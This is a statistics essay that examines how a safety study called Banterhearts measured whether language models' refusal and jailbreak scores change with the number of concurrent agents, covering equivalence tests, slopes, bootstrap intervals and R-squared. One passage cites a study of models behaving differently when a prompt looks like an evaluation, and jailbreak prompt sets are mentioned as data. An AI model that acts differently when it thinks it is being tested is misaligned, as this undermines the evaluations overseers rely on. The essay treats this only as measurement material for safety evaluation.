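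The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes judging a claim by its *severity*, the probability that the study would have produced a worse result if the claim were false. For the claim that Llama's score fell by less than 3 pp, severity is the probability of seeing a fall larger than the observed 0.16 pp if the true fall were 3 pp. This equals one minus the p-value of the lower test. The main difference from TOST is that the researcher can calculate severity for every possible limit. For Llama, it is above 0.999 for a fall of less than 3 pp, 0.95 for less than 0.48 pp (the end of the 90% interval) and 0.58 for less than 0.2 pp.

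The table shows the results of these methods for Llama's step from one agent to two, both as Banterhearts ran it and in a hypothetical version with separate prompts and the same averages. The Bayes factors use the default prior width.

| Method | Same 468 prompts | Separate sets of 468 |
|---|---|---|
| TOST | Equivalent (−0.48 to +0.16) | Undecided (−4.5 to +4.1) |
| Region of practical equivalence | Equivalent (−0.54 to +0.22) | Undecided (−5.3 to +5.0) |
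| Severity of "fell by less than 3 pp" | Above 0.999 | 0.86 |
| Bayes factor for exactly zero | 14 | 14 |
| Bayes factor for a change inside ±3 pp | Over a million | About 40 |

All the methods favour "no effect that matters" when the prompts are the same. With separate prompts they disagree, and the interval Bayes factor of 40 is the most surprising result, since TOST could not have passed there whatever the averages were. The reason is again the default prior width, which gives a change inside the margin a prior probability of only 7%. The data raise that to about 75%. The Bayes factor is large because it measures this increase, but there is still a one in four chance that the true change is bigger than 3 pp.

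### Whether the methods really differ

Statisticians have argued over this kind of disagreement for several years. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023, first online in 2021), Maximilian Linde and colleagues used a large simulation to compare TOST, the region of practical equivalence and the interval Bayes factor. They recommended that researchers rely more on the interval Bayes factor because the other two methods could hardly ever detect equivalence in small samples.

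Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factor did better only because it was more lenient. In the original simulation, with a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, it had wrongly declared equivalence more than 60% of the time at the usual thresholds of 3 and 10. They reran the study with 1,836 combinations of effect size, sample size, margin and prior, simulating 25,000 datasets for each. When they adjusted the Bayesian methods so that each would wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time, the differences between the methods nearly vanished. To meet the 5% limit, the Bayes factor needed a threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the scenario.

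TOST still performed worse in small samples, so Campbell and Gustafson recommend a different frequentist test for them. It declares equivalence if the size of the observed difference is below a cut-off, set so that this would happen only 5% of the time if the true effect equalled the margin. A study can pass this test however noisy it is, which is not true of TOST. The unpaired version of Llama's data would pass, because the observed difference of 0.16 pp is below the cut-off of 0.32 pp.

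That pass is very weak evidence of equivalence. A difference this small would turn up about 10% of the time if the true change were zero, and 5% of the time if it were 3 pp. The test has the stated error rate, but the study can barely distinguish a factor with no effect from one whose effect equals the margin. An operator would see this immediately from the interval of −4.5 to +4.1 pp, which is a good reason to publish the interval with any of these tests.

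Linde and colleagues replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that the calibrated results have "little bearing on how these approaches are used in practice". This is a fair point, since most researchers use the default thresholds without calibrating them. But it also seems a reason to be cautious about the interval Bayes factor in safety work, where wrongly declaring a factor harmless is usually the worse mistake.

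Part of the dispute also comes from how the simulation counted results. A failed TOST is not a decision that the conditions differ, but Linde and colleagues described TOST in small samples as reaching "a foregone decision for non-equivalence". Göppert, Meyen and Franz argue in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes* for comparing the methods with "undecided" as a permitted answer. This is the natural set-up for a safety evaluation, because the operator can run more prompts if the result is undecided.

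Campbell and Gustafson accept that a Bayesian may want to minimize the average harm from mistakes instead of capping one error rate. Even by that standard, 40 would not be enough in the unpaired case. An operator who thinks wrongly declaring the factor harmless is 20 times as bad as wrongly withholding the claim should want odds of at least 20 to 1 that the change is inside the margin, but the odds here are about 3 to 1.

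### Equivalence tests in model evaluation

Tests against a margin are beginning to appear in research on evaluating language models. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that claiming two ways of measuring a model agree requires an equivalence test, and that a non-significant result from a significance test is not a valid substitute. Its protocol combines a mathematical argument about how large the effect could be with a TOST on paired data, using a margin set in advance.

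Researchers use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words to measure its confidence in an answer, but companies that sell access to a model often return probabilities for only the few most likely words. The paper examines whether this truncation distorts expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It shows mathematically that, on four-choice questions, truncation can't distort the model's confidence by more than a limit set by the probability of the answer letters missing from the list. In experiments with four set-ups, truncation changed the calibration error by at most 0.00006, well within the equivalence margin of 0.02.

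The paper also compared three pairs of measurement conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with a margin of 0.015 on the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome). All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, which changed the randomness of the model's answers, the interval excluded zero, so there was evidence of a difference, but it was unclear whether the difference was large enough to matter. A paper that relied on significance tests would probably have reported an effect in that comparison and no effect in the other two.

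Under the same protocol, changing how the probabilities were combined into one confidence figure changed the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, at least seven times the margin. The audit is about measurement and not safety, but this effect makes its null result on truncation easier to believe, because the procedure could detect differences where they existed.

### Nine comparisons and a chain of steps

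Banterhearts ran nine equivalence tests, comparing each number of agents with the next for each of the three models. Eight passed, and the ninth, for Qwen, failed only because of how the software handled a difference of exactly zero.

Whether nine tests need a correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. The claim that all nine steps are equivalent needs no correction because every test has to pass, which is also why TOST can run two tests at 5% each. But such a claim is hard to establish. If each test had an 80% chance of passing and the tests were independent, all nine would pass only 13% of the time. A researcher who instead presents each step that passed as a finding does need a correction, because they have nine chances to be wrong. For Banterhearts' equivalence results, a correction would hardly matter because the eight passes were so clear.

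A larger gap is that Banterhearts tested only neighbouring levels. It tells operators that safety with two, four or eight agents is statistically equivalent to safety with one, but it reports no equivalence test comparing one agent with four or eight. Equivalence at each step does not establish equivalence across all of them. A model's safety score could fall by 2.5 pp at each of three steps, within the 3 pp margin each time, and end up 7.5 pp lower.

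The published numbers do rule this out for Llama 3.2 3B. The lower ends of its three 90% intervals are −0.48, −0.12 and −0.30 pp, which add up to a fall of at most 0.9 pp from one agent to eight. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound could be wrong up to 15% of the time. A direct paired comparison of one agent with eight would have given a bound with a 5% error rate, and Banterhearts already had the data for it.

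## Measuring the change per unit of the factor

A *slope* is the estimated change in the score for each added unit of the factor. It summarizes the change across all the levels in one number. Banterhearts published a slope for each model but did not test any of the slopes for equivalence.

### Calculating a slope

The usual method, *least squares*, finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the scores. The slope of that line is

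b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the number of agents, y is the safety score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The average of 1, 2, 4 and 8 is 3.75, so the levels are −2.75, −1.75, +0.25 and +4.25 away from it, and the squares of those distances add up to 28.75. The distances themselves add up to zero, so ȳ drops out of the calculation. For Llama 3.2 1B,

b = (−2.75 × 85.36 − 1.75 × 85.47 + 0.25 × 85.68 + 4.25 × 85.48)/28.75 = +0.014 pp per agent

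As a proportion, this is +0.00014, which matches the published +0.000141 after rounding. Going from one agent to eight adds seven agents, so the fitted rise over the whole range is about 0.1 pp.

The score with eight agents influences the slope most, because that level accounts for 18.06 of the 28.75. If that score had been 1 pp lower, the fitted change over the range would have been 1.03 pp lower. The same drop in the score with four agents would have lowered the fitted change by only 0.06 pp. The slope therefore mostly reflects the difference between the score with eight agents and the scores with one and two.

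If each level had its own set of n prompts, the standard error of the slope would be

SE(b) = s/√(n × 28.75)

where s is the typical distance of a single prompt's score from the line. For Llama 3.2 1B, s is about 35 pp and n is 468, which gives 0.30 pp per agent. In a paired design, researchers can instead calculate a slope for every prompt, average the 468 slopes, and get the standard error from how much they vary. The average slope is the same either way.

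Banterhearts does not publish the slopes for individual prompts, but its results for the three steps give an upper bound on the slope's paired standard error. The slope is a weighted sum of the steps, with weights of 0.096, 0.157 and 0.148, so its standard error cannot exceed the same weighted sum of the steps' standard errors. The t statistics imply standard errors of about 0.46, 0.18 and 0.18 pp for the steps, so the paired standard error of the slope is at most 0.10 pp per agent.

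### A margin per agent

To test a slope for equivalence, researchers need a margin in the same units as the slope. They can get one by dividing the largest acceptable total change by the length of the factor's range. For example, a margin of 3 percentage points (pp) over seven added agents is 0.43 pp per agent.

*A statistical test to show negligible trend* (Dixon and Pechmann, 2005) applies this approach to wildlife populations. It proposes calling a trend negligible if the population would take more than 20 years to halve or double. On a logarithmic scale, that is a slope between −0.0346 and +0.0346 per year, or a change of less than roughly 3.5% a year. A looser version uses a halving or doubling time of 10 years, which gives limits of ±0.0693. When the test was applied to four amphibian populations, only one showed significant evidence of a negligible trend.

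The test is TOST with the slope b in place of the difference between two means. Campbell gives a general form that also works when the regression includes other variables. With m as the margin per unit, the two test statistics are (b + m)/SE(b) and (m − b)/SE(b). The R function *Test of negligible trend (two one-sided tests approach)* runs this test on the output of a mixed model, a type of regression that can handle repeated measurements of the same prompts.

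For Llama 3.2 1B, the paired standard error of at most 0.10 gives test statistics of at least 4.4 and 4.1, well above 1.645. The 90% interval runs from −0.15 to +0.18 pp per agent at its widest, which is −1.0 to +1.2 pp over the range, so the slope passes. With the unpaired standard error the interval would be about ±0.5 pp per agent, and the slope would fail. (Banterhearts' published 95% interval of ±0.6 pp per agent is as wide as an unpaired analysis would give.)

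### Small slopes and large effects

A slope can look negligible just because the unit is small. Campbell describes an imaginary study of students' anxiety in which scores fall by about 0.8 points for every extra $51,600 of household income. Per dollar, the fall is 0.000016 points. Because a margin in points per dollar is hard to choose, Campbell suggests standardized slopes, measured in standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the factor. Standardizing makes less sense when the researchers have picked the factor's levels themselves, since adding a run with 16 agents would change the factor's standard deviation and therefore the meaning of the margin. Multiplying the slope by a realistic range of the factor is simpler.

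Drug regulators do this when they check whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) that the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover, and drugs that lengthen it can cause dangerous arrhythmias. Companies measure QT, corrected for heart rate, at many drug concentrations in the blood and fit a line. If a company relies on this analysis, the International Council for Harmonisation's *ICH guideline E14* (European Medicines Agency, 2016) requires the upper end of the 90% interval for the effect to be below 10 milliseconds at the highest clinically relevant exposure. Otherwise the drug needs more extensive ECG monitoring in later trials.

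The limit applies to the predicted effect at a particular concentration, not to the slope itself. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) makes the choice of concentration more exact. It defines "high clinical exposure" as the peak concentration that patients reach on the maximum dose under whichever condition raises it most, such as kidney disease or an interaction with another drug. The equivalent for an operator would be the number of agents on the busiest day, which could be much larger than the average.

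The size of an effect depends on the range of the factor as well as the slope, as two drugs show. *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment* (Sunnåker, Källgren and colleagues, 2025) reports a slope of only 0.0044 ms per ng/mL for moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval. But the drug's concentration reached 2,367 ng/mL, where the predicted effect was 13.0 ms, with a 90% interval from 8.8 to 17.2 ms. The slope contributes 10.4 ms of this, and the model's other terms contribute the rest. *An open‐label, single‐arm, dose‐escalating concentration–QT study to investigate the cardiac effects* reports a slope more than twice as steep, 0.0108 ms per ng/mL, for the antidepressant paroxetine. Its predicted effect at the peak concentration from the highest dose was only 0.42 ms, with an upper limit of 3.5 ms.

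A slope can also be clearly different from zero and still be harmless. In *The effect of the glucosylceramide synthase inhibitor lucerastat on cardiac repolarization*, Mueller, Sidharta and colleagues (2020) estimated that a high dose of lucerastat lengthened QT by 1.69 ms, with a 90% interval from 0.33 to 3.05. The interval excludes zero, but its upper end is less than a third of the limit.

### Beyond the highest level

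Mueller and colleagues say they can exclude an effect above 10 ms at concentrations up to about 34 µg/mL. Their intervals at lower concentrations suggest that the upper limit at 34 µg/mL would be only about 4 ms, so the claim probably stops there because they have no data at higher concentrations.

Sunnåker and colleagues faced the same problem with baxdrostat, a drug for high blood pressure. In their first study, with doses up to 5 mg, the upper end of the interval stayed below 10 ms at every concentration they observed. They considered the data insufficient because the doses were so low, so they ran a second trial with doses of 16 and 32 mg. Average peak concentrations in that trial were 181 and 412 ng/mL, well above the 86 ng/mL they cared about, and the upper limits were again below 10 ms.

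Banterhearts tested at most eight agents. It lists this among its limitations and mentions that real deployments may run 32, 64 or more, but it also tells operators to "scale as high as latency allows". The measured slope gives little support for that advice. Going from one agent to 64 adds 63 agents, so a total margin of 3 pp becomes 0.048 pp per agent. The widest interval for Llama 3.2 1B extends beyond that margin to −0.15 pp per agent, which would be a fall of about 9 pp at 64 agents even if the trend stayed linear. Such a fall is unlikely if Ollama really does process requests one at a time, so the case for 64 agents rests almost entirely on how the software works.

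### What a straight line can hide

A slope near zero means that the best-fitting straight line is nearly flat, but the scores may still change with the factor. The table shows four invented patterns of loss in a study with 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents, ignoring sampling error. The last two columns give the fitted change from one agent to eight, first with the factor entered as the number of agents and then as the number of doublings (0, 1, 2 and 3).

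| Loss of safety compared with one agent | Fitted change, count | Fitted change, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pp at two, four and eight agents | −2.7 pp | −3.6 pp |
| 4 pp at eight agents only | −4.1 pp | −3.6 pp |
| 10 pp at four agents only | −0.6 pp | −3.0 pp |
| 5 pp at two and four agents, none at eight | +1.8 pp | 0 |

The worst case is the U-shaped pattern in the last row, where the model is 5 pp less safe with two or four agents, yet one fitted line is perfectly flat and the other rises. In a study large enough to make sampling error negligible, either slope would pass an equivalence test with a total margin of 3 pp.

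In the first row, the entire 4 pp loss occurs when the second agent is added. The fitted change is inside the 3 pp margin if the scale is the number of agents, but outside it if the scale is doublings. Researchers should therefore choose both the scale and the margin in advance. A count makes sense if each extra agent is expected to add about the same harm, and doublings make sense if going from one agent to two is expected to matter as much as going from four to eight.

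When there is no good reason to prefer either scale, researchers can use Tukey's trend test. John Tukey, Joseph Ciminera and John Heyse proposed it in 1985 for drug experiments in which nobody knows the shape of the response. It fits three lines, using the dose, its rank and its logarithm, then takes the largest of the three t statistics and corrects for running three tests. With levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the ranks and logarithms are both equally spaced, so they give the same result. The test is designed to detect a trend. To show equivalence, researchers could instead require the fitted change to stay within the margin on every scale, which needs no correction.

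For Llama 3.2 1B, the choice nearly doubles the fitted change, from 0.10 pp with a count to 0.17 pp with doublings, but both are tiny. The choice matters more for the waiting times in the same study. Qwen's average wait was 657 ms with one agent, 953 with two, 1,380 with four and 4,156 with eight. The fitted slope is 505 ms per agent, but the wait grew by only about 240 ms per agent up to four agents and by almost 700 ms per agent from four to eight. With four agents, the line predicts a wait of 1,913 ms, 39% above the measured average.

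Drug researchers usually check for curvature before they rely on a slope. *A Thorough QT Study to Assess the Effects of Milvexian* added a squared term to its model, found that it was not significant (p = 0.929), and kept the straight line. The check is sensible, but treating a non-significant squared term as evidence of no curvature is the mistake that equivalence tests are meant to prevent. A confidence interval on the curvature would be better because it would show how far the true effect could depart from the line. With only four levels, it is even easier to look at each one.

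An effect can also be present at every dose but hardly grow as the dose rises. In one of ICH's training examples, the relationship between concentration and QT was not significant, but the predicted effect at the peak concentration was 3.3 ms, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. Someone who looked only at the slope would have concluded that the drug had no effect. In the concurrency study, scores with this kind of effect would drop between one agent and two, then stay flat.

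### Comparing every level with the first

Testing each step separately would detect the patterns in the table if the steps were large enough, but it misses a gradual decline. With a margin of 3 pp per step, scores could fall by almost 9 pp over three steps. Researchers who want to limit the total change to 3 pp using neighbouring comparisons have to divide the margin between the steps, for example by allowing 1 pp for each.

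A slope test does not have this problem, because it measures steady decline. However, it assumes a straight line and is only slightly more precise than a direct comparison of one agent with eight. With separate prompts at each level, the standard error of the fitted change over the range is 8% smaller than that of the direct comparison. When a factor has only a few levels, comparing each of them directly with the baseline is usually the better main analysis. Each comparison addresses a question an operator would ask, such as whether four agents are as safe as one, and the results would show either a U-shape or a gradual decline.

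In a psychology master's thesis, Ng (2015) used simulations to compare four equivalence tests for designs that measure the same subjects more than twice: a joint test of all the measurements, two versions of pairwise testing, and the test for a negligible trend. None was best in every situation. A slope is most useful when the factor has many levels with few prompts at each, because comparisons between individual levels would then be too noisy to pass an equivalence test.

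## Bootstrap intervals for a slope

Banterhearts calculated the confidence intervals for its slopes with the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random and recalculating the result. The method needs no formula for the standard error, so it also works for statistics that have no simple one. Researchers have to decide what to redraw, and for Banterhearts' slopes that decision determines whether the interval fits inside the 3 pp margin.

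### The procedure

The bootstrap estimates how much a slope varies by chance without repeating the whole study many times with new prompts, which would be the most direct method but is usually too expensive. It treats the prompts already in the study as a stand-in for the larger pool they came from and draws new samples from them. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) presents this as an extension of the common statistical practice of replacing an unknown quantity with an estimate.

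For a study with 468 prompts and four levels, the steps are:

1. Draw 468 prompts at random from the study's 468, putting each one back after drawing it. Whenever a prompt comes up, take its scores at all four levels.
2. Average the scores at each level.
3. Fit a line to the four averages and record its slope.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 slopes. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

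A redraw repeats some prompts and omits others, so on average it contains about 296 different prompts. The redrawn slopes vary around the slope the study found, which may differ from the true slope, so the bootstrap shows how precise an estimate is but can't improve it.

### Drawing prompts separately at each level

Banterhearts appears to have done the first step differently. It describes 2,000 redraws in which the bootstrap "resamples within N-level groups", where N is the number of agents. This implies a separate draw of 468 prompts for each number of agents, so the same prompt could be drawn three times for one agent and not at all for eight.

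The published interval widths support this reading. For Llama 3.2 1B, the unpaired standard error of 0.305 pp per agent gives an interval of ±0.60, and Banterhearts published ±0.6. The unpaired formula also reproduces the published widths for the other two models.

An interval of ±0.60 pp per agent becomes ±4.2 pp over seven added agents. The 90% interval over the same range is ±3.5 pp, which is still too wide to fit within the 3 pp equivalence margin.

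Nearly all of this width comes from prompts whose scores never changed. According to the report, Llama 3.2 1B complied with the same 12 of the 100 AdvBench requests and the same nine of the 120 jailbreak prompts at every level. A separate draw for each level includes those 21 failures a different number of times, typically between 17 and 25. If the draw for one agent includes them 17 times and the draw for eight agents includes them 25 times, the safety score falls by 1.7 pp even though none of the model's answers changed.

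### Keeping each prompt's scores together

Hesterberg's general rule is to redraw the data the way the researchers collected them. Banterhearts ran the same prompts at every level, so each redraw should take a prompt's four scores together. Each of the 21 failures then counts equally often at all four levels and has no effect on the slope. Only prompts whose scores changed between levels can make the redrawn slopes vary.

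Banterhearts did not publish the prompt-level scores needed to run this bootstrap, so the last column of the table uses the upper bound on the paired standard error. This bound assumes that the errors in all three steps between levels push the slope in the same direction. The intervals in that column are recalculated rather than published.

| Model | Fitted change, one agent to eight | 95% interval, separate draws | 95% interval, whole prompts (at most) |
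|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.1 pp | ±4.2 pp | ±1.4 pp |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.1 pp | ±4.7 pp | ±0.8 pp |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.1 pp | ±4.2 pp | Not recoverable |

Both Llama models fail the equivalence test at a margin of 3 pp when the bootstrap uses separate draws, but pass easily when it resamples whole prompts. Qwen's paired interval is missing because its first step has a t statistic of exactly zero.

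The true paired intervals are probably narrower still. Neighbouring steps share a level, so a score that is too high by chance makes one step larger and the next one smaller. These errors partly cancel. If the errors in the three steps were unrelated, the interval for Llama 3.2 1B would be about ±0.8 pp.

The published intervals, which use separate draws, show how precise the study would have been with four different sets of 468 prompts. Hesterberg points out that researchers can change how they resample to answer what-if questions like this one. The intervals are useful for planning a study, but they overstate the uncertainty in this one.

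An interval that is too wide makes a false claim of equivalence less likely, but it is also more likely to include zero, which Banterhearts treats as evidence of no effect. Its validation table requires that the interval "spans zero for all models". If the fitted line for Llama 3.2 1B had fallen by 3 pp from one agent to eight, the published method would have given an interval from −7.2 to +1.2 pp, which includes zero, whereas the paired interval would have excluded it.

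### When prompts are related

Drawing whole prompts can make an interval too narrow if some of the prompts are closely related. The jailbreak set in the concurrency study has 30 harmful requests, each written in one direct version and three versions that use different jailbreak templates. A model that refuses one version of a request is probably more likely to refuse the others, so a bootstrap should draw from the 30 requests and include all four versions of each one drawn. This makes no difference to Llama 3.2 1B's slope, because its jailbreak scores never changed. For a factor that did change them, treating the 120 prompts as independent would overstate the precision.

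*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, compares 1,200 pairs of proposals. The pairs are not independent, because they come from 200 groups of four proposals based on the same literature, with six pairs in each group. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the confidence intervals for the four models 11% to 27% wider. An interval 27% wider is about as wide as one from 740 independent pairs. The models still ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

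A study that compares several models or conditions should also use the same draw for all of them. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), which tests how language models classify companies' statements, drew from 253 items and applied each draw to every model, scoring rubric and temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers). *MisleadQA* (2026) did the same with clusters of related questions. Drawing new items for each model would have lost the benefit of pairing in either study, as happened in Banterhearts.

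Prompts can be related in more than one way. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of a temporary dip in performance during language model training, prompts share both test items and sentence templates. For its main intervals, the paper redrew templates first and then items within each template. It had only three templates in one part of the study and four in another. With three, one redraw in nine repeats a single template three times, so the interval depends heavily on which three the researchers happened to choose. The paper acknowledges the problem and also reports intervals that keep related items together but do not redraw templates. Banterhearts' jailbreak set also has three templates, far too few to estimate how results would vary across jailbreaks in general.

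### What the interval generalizes to

Resampling prompts estimates how the result would vary with other prompts of the same kind, on the same models and with the same scoring rule. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) states that its intervals do not cover a different sample of models, datasets or families of prompts. To generalize to other models, for example, researchers have to resample models.

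*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) measures how much language models' agreement with human experts, when grading text summaries, depends on how far the experts agree with one another. It also tests whether a new prompt weakens this dependence. The slope comes from 48 points, with 16 models each grading three aspects of quality. To generalize to other models, Hsiao resampled the models 100,000 times, keeping each model's three points together, and found that the new prompt made the slope flatter by 0.143 (p < 0.0001).

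This is good evidence that the improvement would hold for other models like these 16. But at least seven are GPT models from OpenAI, which may behave alike, so the effective number of models is probably smaller than 16. Every redraw also uses the same three aspects of quality, so the interval does not show what would happen with other aspects. Banterhearts tested three models, too few for this kind of bootstrap, so its case that concurrency is harmless for other models has to rest on how Ollama works.

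Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far an AI agent's expressed values shift when the answers it reads from other agents become more extreme. Each slope comes from a line fitted to about 11 points, one for each strength of influence, and each point averages the agent's answers to ten questions. They computed the bootstrap intervals by resampling these averaged points. For the value "preserving my public image", the slope was 1.05, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.44.

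These published intervals reflect how closely the points follow a line, but every redraw uses the same ten questions, so the intervals leave out how much the slope depends on the choice of questions. When Liu and colleagues estimated the slopes again with five new questions for each of their 56 values, the rank correlation between the old and new slopes was 0.60. They reasonably read this as a sign that the pattern is reproducible, and using only five questions adds some noise. But the correlation also shows that the slope for a single value could change considerably with different questions.

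The same method would be especially misleading with four levels. Redrawing Llama 3.2 1B's four plotted averages gives a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.11 pp per agent, or about −0.35 to +0.77 pp over the range. This excludes the 1.6% of redraws that contain only one level and therefore have no slope. The interval is much narrower than the published one, but both ends come from redraws with only two different levels. The same four averages would give an equally wide interval if they came from 20 prompts instead of 468.

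Repeated runs are another possible unit to resample. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether telling models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles that require many exact steps in sequence. They ran each condition three times at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, so any differences between runs came from the servers and hardware.

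A bootstrap was rejected because three run averages allow only ten distinct redraws. The lowest average is drawn all three times in 3.7% of redraws, and so is the highest. Because 3.7% is more than 2.5%, a 95% interval would run from the lowest average to the highest. If runs vary symmetrically around the true average, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

But Guo and colleagues used the three run averages for equivalence tests with a margin of 5 percentage points, and the tests passed. The results are evidence about further runs on the same puzzles, but provide very little evidence about new puzzles. The paper acknowledges that the runs are not independent samples and calls the equivalence claim suggestive. It adds that a paired test on its 5,000 puzzles would have been stronger and would have needed no extra model calls. The authors could not run one because they had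 not kept a record linking each puzzle's outcomes across conditions.

### Types of interval and small samples

The five steps above give a *percentile interval*, the simplest kind of bootstrap interval. Hesterberg warns that it is too narrow in small samples, partly because redrawn data vary slightly less than the population does. For an average of n values, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), a shortfall of about 18% with three values, 2.5% with 20 and 0.1% with 468. Unlike an ordinary t interval, the percentile interval also makes no allowance for error in the estimated spread. Because of these two problems, a nominal 95% interval for normally distributed data contains the true average about 90% of the time with ten values and 93% with 20, and the percentage is often lower for skewed data.

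Redrawing within many small groups can also make the bootstrap standard error too small, even in a large study. A British government department that Hesterberg taught wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare fraud with two people in each group. The standard error would have been 29% too small however many groups there were.

Two other kinds of interval are designed to correct for bias and skew. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval uses different percentiles of the same sorted slopes. Its bias correction depends on the share of redrawn slopes that fall below the original estimate. If the share is 54% instead of 50%, the 95% interval runs roughly from the 3.9th percentile to the 98.5th. The acceleration term adjusts the percentiles further if the standard error changes with the true value, as it does for refusal rates near 100%. BCa intervals usually handle skew better than percentile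 intervals, but they can still be too narrow when there are few units.

The *bootstrap-t interval* requires a standard error for every redraw. With b as the original slope and b* and SE* as the slope and standard error in a redraw, the researcher calculates

t* = (b* − b)/SE*

and finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*. These replace the usual −1.96 and +1.96. If they are −2.6 and +1.8, the interval runs from 1.8 standard errors below the original slope to 2.6 above it. The ends swap sides because a redraw that is too low suggests that the original estimate may be too low as well. This method is often the most accurate for skewed data, but it becomes unstable if the standard error is close to zero in some redraws.

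*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had this difficulty with 20 test items. The study examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. It had 84 responses per item and correctly redrew items instead of responses. For one effect on refusals, the 95% percentile interval excluded zero (0.04 to 1.03), but the bootstrap-t method, using the same redraws, gave a p-value of 0.062, which is not significant at the 5% level.

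The disagreement was larger for harmful compliance, which was rare. The effect was negative in 99.5% of redraws, but the bootstrap-t p-value was 0.18 because a few redraws had almost no variation in harmful compliance and gave erratic standard errors. The paper instead relied on a conventional test, which gave a p-value of 0.025. The erratic standard errors are a good reason to distrust the bootstrap-t result, but the conventional test depends on large-sample theory, which is also doubtful with 20 items and a rare outcome. It would be safer to treat this finding as unsettled and test more items.

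A paired comparison of safety scores can have the same problem even with hundreds of prompts, because only prompts whose scores change affect the result. When Llama 3.2 3B went from one agent to two, between four and 13 of its 468 prompts changed score. If four changed, about 2% of redraws would contain none of them, and in those redraws both the change and its standard error would be zero. If no prompt changed score, every redraw would give zero and the interval would have no width. Evaluators should report how many prompts changed score alongside the interval.

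### How many redraws are enough

In 1993 Bradley Efron, the bootstrap's inventor, suggested that 200 redraws, or even 25, were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. Hesterberg considers 1,000 adequate for a rough answer but recommends at least 10,000 when accuracy matters, partly because computers are now much faster.

With 2,000 redraws, random variation in the redraws moves each end of a 95% interval by about 6% of a standard error. For Llama 3.2 1B's published interval, that shift is 0.13 pp over the whole range, and 10,000 redraws would reduce it to 0.06 pp. Both are negligible compared with the interval's half-width of 4.2 pp. Very small p-values need more redraws, because 2,000 are too few to show that a one-sided p-value is below about 0.0005. Hsiao's 100,000 were enough to support p < 0.0001.

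More redraws locate the percentiles more accurately, but they don't make the interval narrower. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) makes this point about its own 10,000 redraws, and its intervals are still wide for a test set of 45 questions. A million redraws would still leave Banterhearts' interval at about ±4.2 pp. If Banterhearts had used separate prompts at each level, it would have needed about 690 per level, instead of 468, for Llama 3.2 1B's 90% interval to fit inside the 3 pp margin. The 468 it had were enough with whole-prompt redraws.

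## What R-squared means when scores barely move

Banterhearts also published an *R-squared* (R²) for each slope. This is the share of the variation in the plotted scores that the fitted line accounts for. If y is the score at each level, ȳ the average score and ŷ the score that the line predicts, then

R² = Σ(ŷ − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the best-fitting line is flat. The published values are 0.11 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.17 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 3B. The number of agents therefore accounts for about half of the variation in Qwen's safety scores, but those four scores differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

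### A ratio of two tiny numbers

The table splits each R² into its two parts, in squared percentage points. The parts come from rounded published scores, so the R² values here differ slightly from the published ones.

| Model | Slope (pp per agent) | Explained variation | Total variation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.014 | 0.0055 | 0.0533 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.012 | 0.0044 | 0.0241 | 0.18 |
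| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.013 | 0.0046 | 0.0083 | 0.56 |

The number of agents explains about the same amount of variation in scores for all three models. Qwen's scores vary the least in total, which gives it the highest R² and makes it look the most affected by the number of agents.

Multiplying all the changes in the scores by the same number does not change R². If Qwen's changes had been 100 times as large and in the opposite direction, its scores would have been 84.94%, 84.94%, 74.94% and 76.94%. The fitted line would then fall by 8.9 percentage points from one agent to eight, a serious loss of safety, but R² would still be 0.56.

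R² is also very sensitive to small changes when the total variation is this low. If one of Qwen's 468 prompts had gone from safe to unsafe with four agents, the four-agent score would have been 0.21 pp lower. R² would have dropped from 0.56 to 0.18, while the slope would have gone from 0.013 to 0.011 pp per agent.

Banterhearts takes the three R-squared values as confirmation that "N explains essentially no variance in safety scores", where N is the number of agents. It then describes Qwen's 0.52 as an artifact of fitting a line to four nearly identical points. That explanation is correct, but it applies equally to the two low values, 0.11 and 0.17, so they are not evidence that N has no effect.

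The claim about variance is true of the R² for individual prompt scores, which vary widely because most are 0 or 1. Fitting the line to all 1,872 of each model's prompt scores (468 at each of four levels) instead of the four averages gives exactly the same slope, but an R² of roughly one millionth. Readers therefore need to know whether an R² was calculated from averages or individual scores.

### How large R² gets by chance

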